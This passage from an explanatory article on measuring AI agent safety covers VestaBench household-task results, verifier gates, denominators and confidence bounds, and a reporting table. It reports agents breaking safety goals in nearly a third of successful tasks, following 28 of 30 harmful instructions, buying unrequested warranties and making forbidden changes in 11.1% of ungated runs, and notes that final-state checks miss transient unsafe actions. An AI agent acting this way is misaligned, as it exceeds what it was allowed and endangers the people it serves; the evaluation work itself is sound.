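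Neither score measures safety on its own. If the agent buys a warranty nobody asked for, it loses some process points and almost always fails on outcome. An agent stopped by a login page also fails on outcome, although it did no harm. Safety violations therefore need a separate score.

*VestaBench* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) gives 150 simulated household tasks separate success goals and safety goals. In one task, the success goal is a slice of toast on a plate and the safety goal is that the toaster is off. Some tasks also contain a trap, such as bread already in the toaster, and 30 are harmful instructions that the agent should decline.

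The benchmark's main safety rate counts only plans that are both successful and safe, so it measures safe success. With GPT-4.1 mini as planner and GPT-4.1 giving feedback between attempts, the success rate was 54% and the safety rate 38% on the 100 tasks built in the VirtualHome simulator. Most of the other 62% of plans had failed at the task, so 62% is not the share of plans that were dangerous.

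The breakdown by difficulty separates the ordinary tasks from the harmful instructions. The agent completed 52 of the 70 ordinary tasks but only 36 of them safely, so nearly a third of its successes broke a safety goal. It declined only two of the 30 harmful instructions. Removing the safety guidelines from the prompt lowered the success rate by 3 points and the safety rate by 10, so a success score alone would have hidden most of the effect.

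Sadhu and colleagues check both kinds of goal only in the final state of the home. A robot that opens a running microwave and closes it again would break one of their written guidelines and still pass. A check after every action would catch this. Running the same tasks with a gate would extend the benchmark from planners to planner-verifier pairs.

### Denominators, zeros and repeated runs

The shop's unsafe execution rate differed depending on whether the denominator was proposals or executed actions. Neither rate measures the share of runs with a violation, which is the risk a customer faces. Retries also distort the rate per proposal. If a planner repeats a refused request five times, the log gains five proposals and the rate falls, even though the number of violations is the same. Reporting the rate per run as well makes this distortion visible.

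A count of zero also needs an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The lunar rover's gate allowed no hazardous actions in 21,000 random trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.014%. It also allowed none in 58 detailed runs, but with those runs alone, the true rate could be about 5%. The sample size for a miss rate is the number of unsafe proposals, so a verifier that catches all 100 unsafe proposals in a log of 1,000 could still have a true miss rate of 3%.

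The formula requires independent trials, and repeated runs of one task are not independent. They share the same request, the same records and often the same trap, so a planner that fails once will probably fail again. With k runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the results are worth roughly this many independent runs:

effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

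In Im's study, 11.1% of the 540 runs without a gate contained a forbidden change. Because these runs came from only 90 tasks, Im calculated the 95% interval by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random, with all their runs, and got 6.1% to 16.5%. Treating the runs as independent would have given about 8.5% to 13.8%. Im's interval is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. Adding tasks would narrow the interval more than repeating the same ones.

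Repeating a test adds almost no information when the guard is fixed and the proposal is scripted. Zheng and colleagues tested 16 operations under 11 conditions and repeated each combination 20 times, for a total of 3,520 decisions. If those decisions were independent, zero unsafe writes would give an upper bound of 0.09% on the rate of unsafe writes. But there are only 176 distinct combinations, and about 80 of them would have led to an unsafe write without a guard. Based on those 80, the upper bound on the guard's miss rate is nearly 4%. Zheng and colleagues report the zeros as counts and claim no bound.

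### What to report

Wan and colleagues ask robot researchers to state the number of independent runs behind every rate and to report the two kinds of verifier error separately. The table below follows both practices for a planner and a verifier, using the shop's 1,000 proposals as examples. The 95% intervals assume that the proposals are independent, and they would be wider if tasks were repeated. The interval for the miss rate is wide because only 100 proposals were unsafe. A full report would also include the list of rules, the source of the ground truth, and separate results for planted faults.

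| Measure | Calculation | Where to measure it | Shop example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning correctness | Right steps ÷ all proposals | Record-only runs | 800 of 1,000: 80% (77% to 82%) |
| Unsafe proposal rate | Unsafe proposals ÷ all proposals | Record-only runs | 100 of 1,000: 10% (8% to 12%) |
| Miss rate | Unsafe proposals admitted ÷ unsafe proposals | Replay | 4 of 100: 4% (1% to 10%) |
| False-block rate | Safe proposals refused ÷ safe proposals | Replay | 18 of 900: 2% (1% to 3%) |
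| Unsafe execution rate | Unsafe actions that ran ÷ all proposals, plus the share of runs with at least one | Runs with blocking on | 4 of 1,000: 0.4% (0.1% to 1.0%) |
| Safe success | Runs that reach the goal with no violation ÷ all runs | Runs with blocking on | Needs complete runs |
| Cost | Tokens, time and human reviews, per run and per safe success | Runs with blocking on, compared with no verifier | Needs complete runs |
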